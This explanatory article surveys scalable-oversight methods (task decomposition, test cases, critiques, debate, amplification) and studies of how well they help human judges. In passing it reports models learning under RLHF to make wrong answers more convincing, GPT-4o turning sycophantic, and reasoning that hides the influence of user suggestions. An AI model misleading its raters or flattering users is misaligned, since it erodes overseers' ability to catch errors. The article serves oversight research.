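# Task decomposition, test cases and critiques as help for people who judge AI outputs

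## Why do people need help judging AI outputs, and what help can a model give?

Developers train language models partly on people's verdicts about the models' answers, and those verdicts become less reliable as the answers grow longer and more technical. A model can help people judge by splitting an answer into parts that they check separately (task decomposition), supplying an input together with the output a correct program should give for it (a test case), or pointing out a specific flaw in ordinary language (a critique). The problem of supervising AI on tasks that people cannot easily evaluate unaided is called scalable oversight, a term that also covers methods for dealing with the problem, including these three.

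*Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difficulty with a database query, a short program that retrieves records from a database. Someone asks a model for a query that finds the first names of students who own both a cat and a dog. The model's query lists the first names of cat owners and the first names of dog owners, then returns the names that appear in both lists. This is wrong, though it sounds right, because two students can share a first name. If Alice Jones owns only a dog and Alice Smith owns only a cat, the query returns "Alice" even though neither student owns both. According to the paper, even experts find it hard to pick out the correct query by reading the code.

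### How a rating becomes part of the model

If a user approves that query, one list comes out wrong, but if a rater approves it during training, the approval becomes training data. The standard method for turning ratings into behaviour is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used RLHF to build InstructGPT with a team of 40 contractors. RLHF has three steps.

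1. The contractors write good answers to a set of prompts, and the developers train the language model to imitate them (about 13,000 prompts).
2. The contractors rank several of the model's outputs for the same prompt. The developers use these rankings, on about 33,000 prompts, to train a reward model, a separate model that predicts which output the contractors would prefer.
3. The language model answers another 31,000 or so prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that it produces high-scoring answers more often. This step uses no new human labels.

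The method is very good at fitting a model's outputs to people's preferences. People preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times its size. But Ouyang and colleagues note that the method optimises for the stated preferences of a specific group of people, mostly their own contractors and researchers, so it rewards correctness only as far as those people recognise it.

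*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three quantities. *R\** is what the developer wants, such as a correct program. *R*<sup>human</sup> is the rating an individual person gives, usually under time pressure. *R*<sup>train</sup> is the automatic substitute for human ratings, typically a reward model, that training maximises. Because this substitute imitates the raters' judgements, it also reproduces their weaknesses.

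Not every weakness does the same damage. If one rater in ten clicks the wrong button at random, the errors mostly wash out over thousands of comparisons. Mistakes that raters *share* don't wash out. Nearly everyone who skims the cat-and-dog query will approve it, so a good reward model will predict approval, and the language model will then collect reward for matching students by first name. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, worried about just this: a model that learns to give answers which look good to the evaluator and have systematic flaws that exploit human biases. (Wen and colleagues later ran the experiment with human judges, and found that RLHF made a model's wrong answers more convincing.)

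Something similar happened in ChatGPT. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then one of the product's main models, and on April 28 it began rolling the update back because the model had become noticeably sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and users sometimes favour agreeable responses. The signal's own effect is unclear because the update included several changes, and OpenAI thinks the combination caused the problem. Before launch, the company had also tried the model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. That test relied on the same sort of judgement as the reward signal, so it was prone to the same error.

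Human judgement still matters, although much training now does without human raters. For mathematics and code, developers often use rewards that a computer can verify, for instance by comparing an answer with a known solution. For open-ended tasks, they increasingly use rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria that an AI judge scores one by one. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes both methods alongside RLHF. But developers still use human preferences. *JudgmentBench* (2026) counts preference ratings and rubrics as the two dominant forms of supervision where no automatic check exists, and Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 still lists preference selection among the jobs of the company's paid crowd workers. People also have to decide what an automatic check should test. A computer can verify the cat-and-dog query only once someone has supplied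 a correct query to compare it with, or a test that catches the two Alices. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, say that oversight today "bottoms out in human judgement", which seems right, even if people are now often involved less directly.

### What help would look like for the query

Saunders and colleagues call the task whose answer needs judging the *base task*, which here is writing the query. *Assistance* is anything a model produces to help a person judge or repair the answer. The three kinds of assistance might look like this for the cat-and-dog query.

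A **decomposition** would break the query into three steps: list the first names of cat owners, list the first names of dog owners, and keep the names that occur in both lists. The person then checks each step against the request. The first two steps look fine. At the third, the person can ask whether a name that occurs in both lists must belong to one student, which is a narrower question than whether the whole query is right.

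A **test case** would be a tiny database containing Alice Jones with her dog and Alice Smith with her cat, plus the output that a correct query should give, which is an empty list. The query returns "Alice" instead. The person needs no knowledge of the query language, only the ability to read two rows and see that neither student has both pets. (Finding such a revealing little database automatically takes a search procedure.)

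A **critique** would be, for example, "This query compares first names instead of students, so it will wrongly return a name if one student with that name has a cat and another has a dog." The person still has to decide whether that is true.

To find out whether such help works, researchers need to compare the judges' verdicts with *gold labels*, the verdicts that a study treats as correct. Wen and colleagues took gold labels for reading-comprehension questions from groups of three to five people who had no time limit, and gold labels for programs from an average of 34 tests per problem. But gold labels depend on human judgement, which can be wrong. Zhong and colleagues reviewed 240 database queries that experts had written for a widely used dataset and corrected 61 of them.

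A *false positive* is a wrong answer that the judge accepts as correct, such as an approved cat-and-dog query. Rejecting a correct answer also does harm, but in RLHF only a false positive rewards the model for being wrong.

### The assumption underneath

Help of this kind is worth giving only if checking it is easier than checking the answer. Saunders and colleagues call this a key assumption, and give the example that verifying a reported bug is easier than finding bugs. In the cat-and-dog query, a judge without help has to think of two students who share a first name to find the flaw, but a judge who has been shown the flaw can confirm it by looking at two rows.

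Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, made an older, similar-sounding assumption that for many tasks it is easier to evaluate an outcome than to produce it. This lets people train a model to do things they could not do themselves. But evaluation can be easier than production and still be too hard. Many people who could never write a database query could form an opinion on one that a model has explained to them, and many of them would approve the faulty query with the two Alices. Assistance is meant for cases like this.

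Computer scientists formalize the gap between finding and checking a solution with two classes of problems, P and NP. P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. NP contains the problems whose solutions a computer can *check* in polynomial time. Leike and colleagues give the example of finding a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once. Nobody knows a method that finds such a trip in polynomial time for every network, but anyone can follow a proposed trip and check that it visits each point once. Most researchers believe that P and NP differ, which would mean that some problems are harder to solve than to check, but nobody has proved this.

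Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) applied the analogy to human judges in *AI safety via debate*. Here, *H* is the judge's yes-or-no verdict and *q* is the question.

- *H(q)*: the judge answers the question alone. This corresponds to P.
- ∃*x*. *H(q, x)*: a model finds an answer *x* that the judge approves. This corresponds to NP, and to ordinary RLHF.
- ∃*x* ∀*y*. *H(q, x, y)*: a model finds an answer *x* that the judge still approves whatever objection *y* an opponent brings up.

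In the third line, the judge gets help. Suppose *x* is the cat-and-dog query, *y* is a small database, and the judge only has to say whether the output of *x* on *y* is right. The database with the two Alices is a *y* on which the query gives the wrong output. Finding that database is the hard part, and the judge doesn't have to do it. Adding more rounds (objections to objections, and so on) lets the method handle harder problems. If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the size of the question, the method can handle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can decide with a polynomial amount of memory.

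This is somewhat reassuring, but Irving and colleagues say that these are only analogies, and a tired person with little time is not equivalent to a polynomial-time algorithm. A bigger problem is that the formula covers *every* objection *y*, whereas a real assistant offers a handful. One valid objection shows that the answer is wrong, but when the assistant finds none, the judge cannot tell whether the answer is correct or the assistant was too weak to find the flaw.

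Leike and colleagues concede that the assumption also fails outright for bare yes-or-no questions, where checking the answer amounts to answering the question again, though they think it holds if the user also demands an explanation. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that decomposing a task may leave parts that are still matters of judgement on which experts disagree, such as how much weight one experiment deserves. Decomposition still helps as long as each part is easier to judge than the whole, but the paper concludes that how far this holds for AI alignment research is an open question. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes in reviewing earlier work that critics can report flaws that are not there, which the judge then has to check too. Finally, people may not do the checking at all. In the experiments of Shi and colleagues, raters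 who had a model's help corrected fewer of the AI's errors than raters who worked without it.

### Three proposals from 2018

The idea of using AI to help people supervise AI took its current shape in 2018, in three proposals that refer to one another.

Decomposition grew out of *iterated amplification*, which Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* to get a training signal for tasks "beyond human scale", such as managing the security of a large computer network. A person breaks a question into subquestions, copies of the current model answer those, and the person combines the results. The model then learns to imitate the combined answers, so in the next round the person works with better copies and can take on slightly harder questions.

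*Recursive reward modelling*, from Leike and colleagues, keeps the reward model of RLHF but gives the human evaluator an assistant that people have already trained in the same way on a simpler task. Their example is a model that writes fantasy novels. Reading every draft would take far too long, so helper models summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop, and the person uses this information to rate the novel. Leike and colleagues warned that if the helpers leave out some aspect of the novel, the writing model is free to do anything with it. They also warned that a helper's small mistakes might lead to larger mistakes in the model it helps to train.

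In *debate*, two models argue before a human judge, and each tries to win. For example, one recommends Alaska for a holiday and the other Bali. The first objects that the passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Debate relies on a claim by Irving and colleagues that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A critique is roughly the first objection in such a debate, and the judge decides whether it holds.

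None of the three papers tested whether the help improves people's judgement. The amplification experiments used five toy problems with a hand-coded algorithm in the person's place, and Christiano and colleagues said the results did not show whether humans can decompose interesting real tasks. The debate paper's one experiment used an image classifier as the judge. The recursive reward modelling paper set out a research agenda. Experiments with human judges came later, and in 2024 Wen and colleagues listed task decomposition, test case generation, critique and debate as the typical strategies for assisting human evaluators. They also complained that most of that work, except for Saunders and colleagues' study, had not tested the help on subtle, misleading errors.

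### Helping the judge is different from fixing the answer

A model can use all of these techniques on its own work, with no person involved, and much of the research is about that. Saunders and colleagues trained their models both to help people judge answers and to improve the models' own answers, and one of their examples shows the difference. A reader asks for the setting of a story, and the answer describes a medieval kingdom. The critique is that the answer should mention that the setting is a video game. A person who sees this critique can check it against the story, and may change their verdict on the answer. The model can also use the critique to write a new answer, which places the kingdom "in the video game Minecraft". The new answer is better, but the person has to judge it with no more help than they had with the first.

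*Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming* (2024) observes that most work on splitting tasks aims to improve the model's own performance. The paper instead aims to improve what it calls *assistive value*, which is whether a split lets people repair a faulty program and how quickly they can do it. A split could improve the model's performance but have low assistive value, for example if it produced forty fragments that no human could follow.

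Self-correction may still be very useful, since a model that makes fewer mistakes leaves fewer for the judge to miss. But Saunders and colleagues doubt that it can replace help for the judge. To train a model to refine answers, people have to write the improved answers themselves, so it is unclear whether the method can go beyond what people can already do. The researchers expect self-correction to become less useful as models grow more powerful.

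## How does splitting a task or solution into parts help someone check it?

In the cat-and-dog example, the decomposition started from a query a model had already written. A model can also split a task before doing it. It could list the cat owners and show that list to the person, then do the same for the dog owners, and combine the lists only after the person has approved both. Someone who sees only first names in the first list can object before the mistake affects the combined list.

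Splitting a task before it is solved shapes the answer, and people supervise the pieces, sometimes without ever looking at the whole. A finished solution can also be split, which leaves it unchanged and only makes it easier to inspect. Most of the theory is about splitting the task first, but the strongest evidence that splitting helps people comes from a study of finished programs.

### Iterated amplification

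In Christiano and colleagues' setup, iterated amplification runs four processes in parallel. A person, *H*, splits the questions, and copies of the current model, *X*, answer the subquestions.

1. *H* receives a question and names a subquestion that would help to answer it. *X* answers the subquestion. After a fixed number of these exchanges, *H* writes an answer to the original question.
2. A second model, *H′*, learns to imitate what *H* did in these sessions, both the choice of subquestions and the way of combining the answers.
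3. *H′* takes the person's place and answers many more questions with the help of *X*.
4. *X* learns to produce the answers from step 3 directly, without any subquestions.

At first *X* answers at random, so the person can only answer questions that need no help. Once *X* has learned to copy those answers, it can start to help the person with harder questions. The person working with copies of *X* should always be slightly more capable than *X* alone, which learns from their answers.

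One of the toy problems has 64 points, each with one arrow that leads to some point. The question is where you end up after following the arrows 13 times from a given point. The splitting rule halves the journey, so you find where the first 6 steps lead, then where 6 more lead from there, and then follow one last arrow. Journeys of two or three steps need no help from *X*, because looking up single arrows is enough. Once *X* has learned those, it can learn journeys of 4 to 7 steps, then 8 to 15, and after five such stages it can handle any journey of up to 63 steps. The algorithm that stood in for the person only had to halve a number and look up an arrow.

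This took little supervision. The researchers consulted the splitting algorithm about 7,000 times for the arrow problem and between 6,000 and 24,000 times for the other four, whereas ordinary training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples. But amplification needed about twice as much computation per question. The team was also slightly less accurate on long journeys than *X* was on the shorter ones that made them up, because an error in any of the shorter answers could make the long one wrong.

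Christiano and colleagues give the realistic example of someone choosing between two designs for a city's transit system. The person could ask copies of the model how useful each design would be, what it would cost and what might go wrong. Each question can be split further. To estimate construction costs, for instance, one copy could look for comparable projects and another could work out how this project differs from them. Combining the answers requires value judgements, such as which risks the city should accept, and Christiano and colleagues hope the model learns these from the person along with the facts.

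Splitting a task among copies of a model has to help, but it can be inefficient. If ten copies working together do even 10% better than one, *X* can still learn from them. For messy real questions, the researchers could support the idea that splitting helps only with an analogy to human organisations, which often outperform individuals despite office politics that copies of a model would not have.

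Amplification splits a task into parts only during training. The finished model answers in one go, and may do so by a quite different route from the one a person taught it. A user who wants to check the answer therefore has no steps to inspect, and has to trust that that person asked sensible subquestions and combined the answers well.

### Summaries of whole books

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) applied a simplified version of the idea to a real task with real raters in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*. They wanted to train GPT-3 to summarise books, mostly novels, averaging over 100,000 words. A person would normally have to read a novel to judge a summary of it. Reading the book took their raters more than 12 hours on average, and writing a summary took another hour.

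Splitting the book requires no judgement. A simple program cuts it into about 200 passages of a page or two. The model summarises each passage, with its summaries of earlier passages as context. The program then joins the summaries in groups of 10 to 13 and the model summarises each group, which leaves about 20 summaries. Two more rounds usually reduce these to one.

Raters supervised individual steps of this process by writing a summary of the text in front of them or choosing the better of two summaries by the model. OpenAI trained the model on these data in much the same way as it later trained InstructGPT. A rater needed about two and a half minutes to read one passage of the book, and then four minutes to write a summary or a minute and a half to compare two. Reading and summarising a whole book took over 50 times as long as one of these small tasks.

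Above the lowest level, raters judged each new summary only against the model's earlier summaries, not against the book, so a summary could earn a good rating by faithfully repeating an earlier mistake. Wu and colleagues liked the idea of letting raters consult the original text as well, but their models could take in only 2,048 tokens (word fragments) at a time, and doing so would have made the raters' work harder.

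To judge the finished summaries, OpenAI still needed people who had read the books. It had two people read each of the 40 most popular books of 2020, which were too new to be in GPT-3's training data. Each person wrote a summary and rated the other summaries from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored a 6, and over 15% scored a 5. Human-written summaries sometimes got these scores too, but on average they were significantly better than the model's, which often read like lists of events.

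The whole-book summaries got significantly lower ratings than any individual step. Someone who saw only the steps' ratings would have overestimated the summaries' quality.

More encouragingly, the raters did not have to supervise every level. One version of the model was trained only on the opening of each book, which covered the first dozen or so passages and the summary that combined them. It did about as well on whole books as a version trained at all levels. Scalable oversight depends on this kind of result, where people supervise the easier part of a task and the training carries over to the harder part. But the version trained at all levels was a weak baseline, because that training went badly for reasons the researchers could not explain, and their last model of this kind was noticeably worse than the one before.

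Unlike amplification, this method also lets a reader trace a summary back to the original text. One model-written summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* suddenly mentions a woman called Laura who has aggressive breast cancer. A reader can look for Laura in the summaries one level down, then in the ones below those, until they reach the page where she appears. Wu and colleagues list this as an advantage of decomposition, though they did not measure how well it works.

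The experiment also did not compare raters who had the intermediate summaries with raters who did not. It therefore shows that splitting a task can make supervision practical, but not that it makes people's verdicts more accurate. Some of the experiment's technical constraints have since disappeared, because current models can take in a whole novel at once, but a person still needs 12 hours to read one.

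### Splitting a finished program

*Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming* describes an experiment that compared people with and without a split. A model wrote a program for a programming contest problem, the program failed some of its tests, and a person tried to repair it. The split version was the same program rewritten as a few named functions, each with a short description of its job. Splitting was meant to leave the program's behavior unchanged, so the researchers ran both versions on the test cases and rejected a split if the outputs differed.

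One of the problems involves two pirates who empty *n* chests of coins. In each move, a pirate picks a number *x* for which chests *x*, 2*x* and 2*x* + 1 all exist, and takes one coin from each of the three that isn't empty. The program should print the smallest number of moves that empties every chest, or −1 if this is impossible. With three chests of 1, 2 and 3 coins, *x* can only be 1, and each move takes a coin from every chest that still has one. The right answer is therefore 3, but the model's program prints 1.

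A bad split of this program has separate functions for bookkeeping, such as adding zeros to the ends of the list of chests, and leaves part of the check for impossible games inside the function that counts the moves. A good split has one function that reads the input, one that decides whether the game can end at all, and one that counts the moves. A person can then start by checking how the program handles impossible games, which are those with a single chest or an even number of chests, because no move can reach the last chest. The function gets these right, so the fault must be in the counting. The person now has less code to search, although the split doesn't identify the fault itself.

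### Assistive value

To put a number on the *assistive value* of a split, the researchers tracked the program's pass rate while a person repaired it:

*η* = ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>*T*</sup> *p*(*t*) d*t*

Here *p*(*t*) is the share of tests that the program passes after the person has worked on it for *t* minutes, and *T* is the total time. Assistive value is the area under the curve of pass rate over time.

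Suppose a program starts with a pass rate of 40% and the person has 60 minutes. If they never improve the program, the assistive value is 0.4 × 60 = 24. If they fix it completely at minute 30, the value is 0.4 × 30 + 1 × 30 = 42. If a better split lets them fix it at minute 12, the value is 0.4 × 12 + 1 × 48 = 52.8. Partial repairs also count. Someone who raises the pass rate to 70% at minute 12 but makes no further progress scores 0.4 × 12 + 0.7 × 48 = 38.4, slightly less than for a complete repair at minute 30.

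To teach a model what a good split looks like, the researchers had several models split each program in five different ways. People repaired the results and then explained how the split had helped or hindered them. The researchers picked just five pairs from these data, each with a split of high assistive value, a split of low assistive value and the comments that explained the difference. They put these examples into the GPT-4 prompts for three stages.

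- In the *critique* stage, the model reads a first attempt at a split and predicts what a human debugger would object to, for example that a check for special cases is buried in a longer function.
- In the *refine* stage, it rewrites the split to meet the objection.
- In the *rank* stage, it compares several rewritten splits and picks the one that it expects to have the highest assistive value.

The critiques here are about the split. They do not tell the person what is wrong with the program.

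### What the experiment found

Thirty programmers, mostly college students, spent 177 hours on the study. Eleven counted as experts because they could solve the hardest category of problems on a popular practice site, and six of the experts had won medals in national or international olympiads. The other 19 could usually solve medium problems. The test set was 30 contest problems for which the model's program had failed at least one test.

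The researchers compared their splits with three alternatives. The first was the original, undivided program. The second was a mechanical split that put every loop and every if-statement into its own function. The third was a split produced by a model that was given examples the researchers had written themselves, without any data from human repairs.

Non-experts fully repaired 30.0% of the programs when they were undivided and 63.3% when they were divided using the learned splits. A program counted as fully repaired if it passed every test. For experts, the rate rose from 56.7% to 90%. Each group repaired ten more programs out of thirty with the splits, and non-experts with the splits did slightly better than experts without them.

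People also worked faster. Non-experts needed 40 minutes to reach an average pass rate of 68% with the undivided programs, and 12 minutes with the learned splits, a speed-up of 3.3 times. For experts the speed-up was 2.4 times. (How long people worked in total is unclear. The instructions told them to stop after 30 minutes if the program still failed, but the researchers also report repair times of 68 and 74 minutes.)

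The mechanical split produced the most functions and the simplest ones, but it helped people less than the learned splits did. Apparently the pieces of a program have to match how a person thinks about the problem, and making them smaller is not enough.

Splitting made little difference on easy problems, which non-experts repaired in less than 25 minutes. Nearly all of the benefit came from problems that took them more than 40 minutes. This makes sense because a person who can keep the whole program in mind gains little from an outline of it. Part of the contrast may come from how the problems were classified, though. If a problem counts as hard because one group happened to struggle with it, the next attempt will tend to go better even without help.

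These effects are large and unlikely to all be due to chance. But the experiment differs from ordinary oversight in important ways.

The biggest difference is that every program in the test was faulty, and the participants' job was to repair it. They never had to decide whether to accept a program, so the experiment could not produce a false positive. They could also submit their code at any time and see how many tests it passed. A rater who has to approve or reject an answer usually has no such score, and the main danger is that they stop looking too early. A clear outline could keep them looking, or it could make a faulty program look trustworthy, and the experiment cannot show which.

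The researchers collected accept-or-reject verdicts only from models. When GPT-4 judged whether its own programs were correct, it was right only 10.2% of the time on one set of problems, so it must have approved most of the faulty ones. With the learned splits, it was right 42.9% of the time. On a second set, its accuracy rose from 26.7% to 62.5%. This is some evidence that splits help with verdicts too, but GPT-4's accuracy was very low without them, and on the first set it still did worse than a coin flip with them.

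The setting was also convenient because contest programs are short, the problem statement specifies exactly what the program should do, and a complete set of tests already exists. Company software often has none of these properties. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and the mistakes of newer models are probably rarer and harder to see. The researchers say that they did not test the subtle errors people tend to overlook, and that even their non-experts were skilled programmers.

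### People cannot tell which split will help

The researchers also showed programmers pairs of splits and asked which would make the repair easier, without letting them try it. Three programmers judged each pair, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with the results of actual repairs. The majority was right 49.5% of the time, which is no better than guessing.

| How the better split was chosen | Correct choices |
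|---|---|
| Programmers' first impressions | 49.5% |
| Lower code complexity, by a standard formula | 48.4% |
| GPT-3.5, no examples | 54.3% |
| GPT-3.5, examples from human repairs | 62.5% |
| GPT-4, no examples | 66.7% |
| GPT-4, examples from human repairs | 78.1% |

This matters for how developers train models to help people. If raters' first impressions are no better than chance, then the obvious method, RLHF on their choices between splits, would teach the model what looks helpful and almost nothing about what helps. People did rate the learned splits as more helpful than the alternatives after finishing a repair, so their judgement seems to be much better once they have used the split.

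Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, found the same problem in a larger study. They had 126 people answer 300 mathematics and trivia questions with the help of step-by-step plans. Language models split the work into steps beforehand, and people carried them out. Before each question, people saw two plans, said which would help them more, and then received one of the two at random. People were generally faster and more accurate with a plan than without one. But the plan that most people preferred was the more helpful one for only 52% of the mathematics questions and 56% of the trivia questions. People did about equally well whether or not they received the plan they preferred.

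In one question, people had to work out how many three-point shots a basketball player made per game, given the total points over 15 games and the number of free throws and two-point shots in each game. There were two correct plans. The first was to calculate the three-pointers for all 15 games together and then divide by 15. The second was to divide the total points by 15 first and then calculate the three-pointers for a single game. Most people preferred the first plan, but 30% of those who used it got the answer right on the first try, compared with 100% of those who used the second. The researchers suspect that the first plan looked more familiar. The second uses smaller numbers, which presumably makes mistakes less likely.

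Models were not much better judges in this study. GPT-4o picked the more helpful plan 59% of the time in mathematics and 56% in trivia, and six reward models scored between 51% and 60%. These scores are well below the 78.1% that GPT-4 reached with programs. Some of the gap may be because GPT-4 had seen examples of splits that helped people, but the tasks are too different to be sure.

### Other studies with human judges

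Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition*, gave 18 people three tools for analysing data with an AI model. The first worked like ChatGPT and solved the whole task at once. The second went step by step and showed its assumptions next to the code for each step, so that people could correct an assumption before the model went on. The third divided the work into three phases (assumptions, plan and code) and let people edit each one. With the two tools that split the task, people felt more in control and found it easier to check the results and correct mistakes, but they did not solve more tasks or finish sooner.

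With 18 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Still, its results fit well with the results on first impressions. People can find a split helpful without getting more done, so studies that only ask participants for their opinion are weak evidence about whether decomposition helps.

Nguyen (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, measured how often people notice mistakes in a model's step-by-step solutions to math problems. When the solution appeared as ordinary text, people detected 73.5% of the errors. An interactive version of the text raised this to 80.6%, a version laid out like a program to 82.5%, and a diagram of the steps to 85.6%. The ordinary text also went step by step, so the experiment does not compare a split solution with an undivided one. It suggests that the same split can help more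 or less depending on how it is displayed, and that some of the benefit of decomposition may be lost if the steps end up in a long block of text.

Whether these findings apply to other tasks depends on whether those tasks can be split into independent parts. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) found that splitting questions helped when the parts were independent, but did not help when people had to detect deception. Shi and colleagues consider it an open question which tasks can usefully be split.

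## When does splitting a task hide the error?

When someone checks an answer part by part, every part can look fine even though the answer as a whole is wrong. The person may then trust the answer more than if they had checked it without splitting it up.

### Small errors add up

Suppose an answer depends on 20 subtasks, each with a 5% chance of error. If the errors are independent, all 20 subtasks are correct only about 36% of the time (0.95<sup>20</sup>). Yet someone who spot-checks a single subtask will find it correct 95% of the time.

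One remedy is to have three people or models do each subtask and take the majority answer. The majority is wrong only if at least two of the three are wrong, which happens 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7% of the time. All 20 subtasks are then right about 86% of the time.

Voting helps much less if the voters make the same mistakes. Suppose the voters decide independently half the time, and the other half they all give the same answer, right or wrong.

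| Who answers each subtask | Errors per subtask | All 20 right |
|---|---|---|
| One worker | 5% | 36% |
| Three independent voters | 0.7% | 86% |
| Three voters who think alike half the time | 2.9% | 56% |
| Any number of voters who think alike half the time | at least 2.5% | at most 60% |

*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives a general formula. If the correlation between any two voters is *r*, then *N* votes are equivalent to *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*r*) independent votes. In the example, *r* is 0.5, so three votes are equivalent to 1.5 independent votes, and a thousand are equivalent to fewer than two.

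Language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models which got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Some of that gap may come from weaker models outvoting stronger ones. But according to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), errors overlap most among accurate models and among models from the same developer. This is a problem because a developer who needs voters will probably want to use copies of its best model.

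Voting among several answers works better when the wrong ones differ from each other. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites a method that raised accuracy on school mathematics problems by 17.9 percentage points by sampling several solutions to each problem and taking the most common answer. The gain shrinks as models become more accurate.

The 36% figure also applies only if a single error makes the answer wrong. That is true of a chain of calculations, but a conclusion that rests on many separate pieces of evidence can still be right if a few of them are wrong.

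### Correct parts, wrong whole

Each of the three steps in the cat-and-dog query does what its description says, so a person who checks them one at a time may never ask whether a shared first name belongs to one student or several.

Splitting a task can also leave out the part that matters. For instance, when Xu and colleagues split conversations into subtasks, the subtasks no longer covered the question of deception.

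Ought, a non-profit research organisation, studied these problems with people who each saw only a fragment of a task. In its first experiments, which Ought (2018) described as exploratory, groups answered reading-comprehension questions by passing subquestions to one another, usually with 90 seconds for each contribution. A question that takes one person 5 to 10 minutes took at least one to two hours this way. In a second set of experiments, people worked on programming puzzles in relay, each spending ten minutes and leaving notes for the next person. They solved 4 of 40 puzzles. Participants sometimes introduced bugs, and later participants could not be sure that the code they inherited was correct. But some participants could not have solved the puzzles alone either, so splitting the work may not have caused the failures.

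Ought then switched from splitting the task to splitting the evaluation of an answer. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes a game in which a judge had to choose between two answers to a question about a music review, but could read at most 650 characters, less than the full review. The answers came from two experts who had read the review, one of whom was trying to mislead the judge. The judge could ask up to six follow-up questions, and each went to another judge, who also had to choose between two answers. Ought had not shown that the method worked reliably. One game was still unfinished after two months, 42 subquestions and 195 pieces of work by 22 people.

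Ought (2020) ran a simpler experiment that produced clearer results. Experts read film reviews and wrote claims about them, 24 true and 25 false. For each claim, an expert wrote subclaims that seemed to support it and picked quotations to support the subclaims. A second expert added quotations that counted against them. Each judge saw only one step, such as a subclaim with its quotations, and at least four people judged every step. A claim passed only if all of its steps passed.

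Judges who saw a claim without any evidence did no better than chance. When judges saw the evidence, the best rule for pooling their judgements accepted 11 claims, of which 10 were true, but it rejected 14 of the 24 true claims. The researchers picked this rule after seeing the data. It relied on roughly the most sceptical judge of each step, so very few sceptics could block a step. Under another rule, a step passed if about three quarters of its judges thought it more likely true than not. That rule accepted 9 of the 25 false claims and rejected 12 of the true ones.

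In eight of those nine cases, judges had overlooked missing evidence. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's *political statement* had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the reviewer emphasised the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading. But the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert saw this but couldn't say so, because rebuttals had to be quotations and the reviewer never explicitly ruled out the politics.

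Other errors came from the fragments themselves. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists, and in the supporting quotations the reviewer called the characters "rich kids" and "brats". Other parts of the review show that they are adults, one of them a college graduate, but these remarks were too scattered to fit into a short quotation.

Ought proposed letting the second expert object in their own words, but had not tried it. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes a related remedy used in experiments with human debaters and judges. Each round includes an extra question about whether the answers to the subquestions support the overall answer, so an honest debater can attack the inference even if every individual statement is true. Barnes and Christiano give no figures for how much this rule helped.

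### Steps that did not produce the answer

Working on a fragment can also help, because it keeps out information that would bias the answer. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tested this on a language model in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*. They wanted the model's stated reasoning to be *faithful*, that is, to reflect how the model actually reached its answer. If the stated reasoning is unfaithful, a person can check every step and still not find the cause of a mistake.

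One question was whether The Shins formed before Paramore. The model could reason in ordinary text, or list subquestions (such as when each band formed) and answer them in the same text. In the third method, *factored decomposition*, it answered each subquestion in a separate context, without seeing the original question or anything the user had said about it.

The researchers tested faithfulness in several ways. In one test, they put a mistake into a reasoning step and checked whether the final answer changed, as it should if the model relies on its reasoning. In another, the user suggested a wrong answer. The model never mentioned these suggestions in its reasoning, so any drop in accuracy was evidence that they had influenced the model in a way a reader could not see.

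| | Ordinary reasoning | Subquestions in one context | Subquestions in separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers that changed after a planted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

Separate contexts made the reasoning more faithful on both tests but lowered accuracy by about four points. One reason may be that the model sometimes wrote subquestions that made no sense without the original question. Merely listing subquestions did not reduce the influence of the user's suggestion on the model, and may have increased it.

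Radhakrishnan and colleagues used four sets of multiple-choice questions and a single model, built on the same base as Claude 1.3, so the numbers may be quite different for current models. More faithful steps should make errors easier to find, but the researchers had no human checkers, so they did not test whether people find more errors.

### Obfuscated arguments

An argument can contain an error that nobody can locate, even if the steps are faithful and someone checks how they fit together. Barnes and Christiano ran into this when they tested debate on physics problems, and they call it the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

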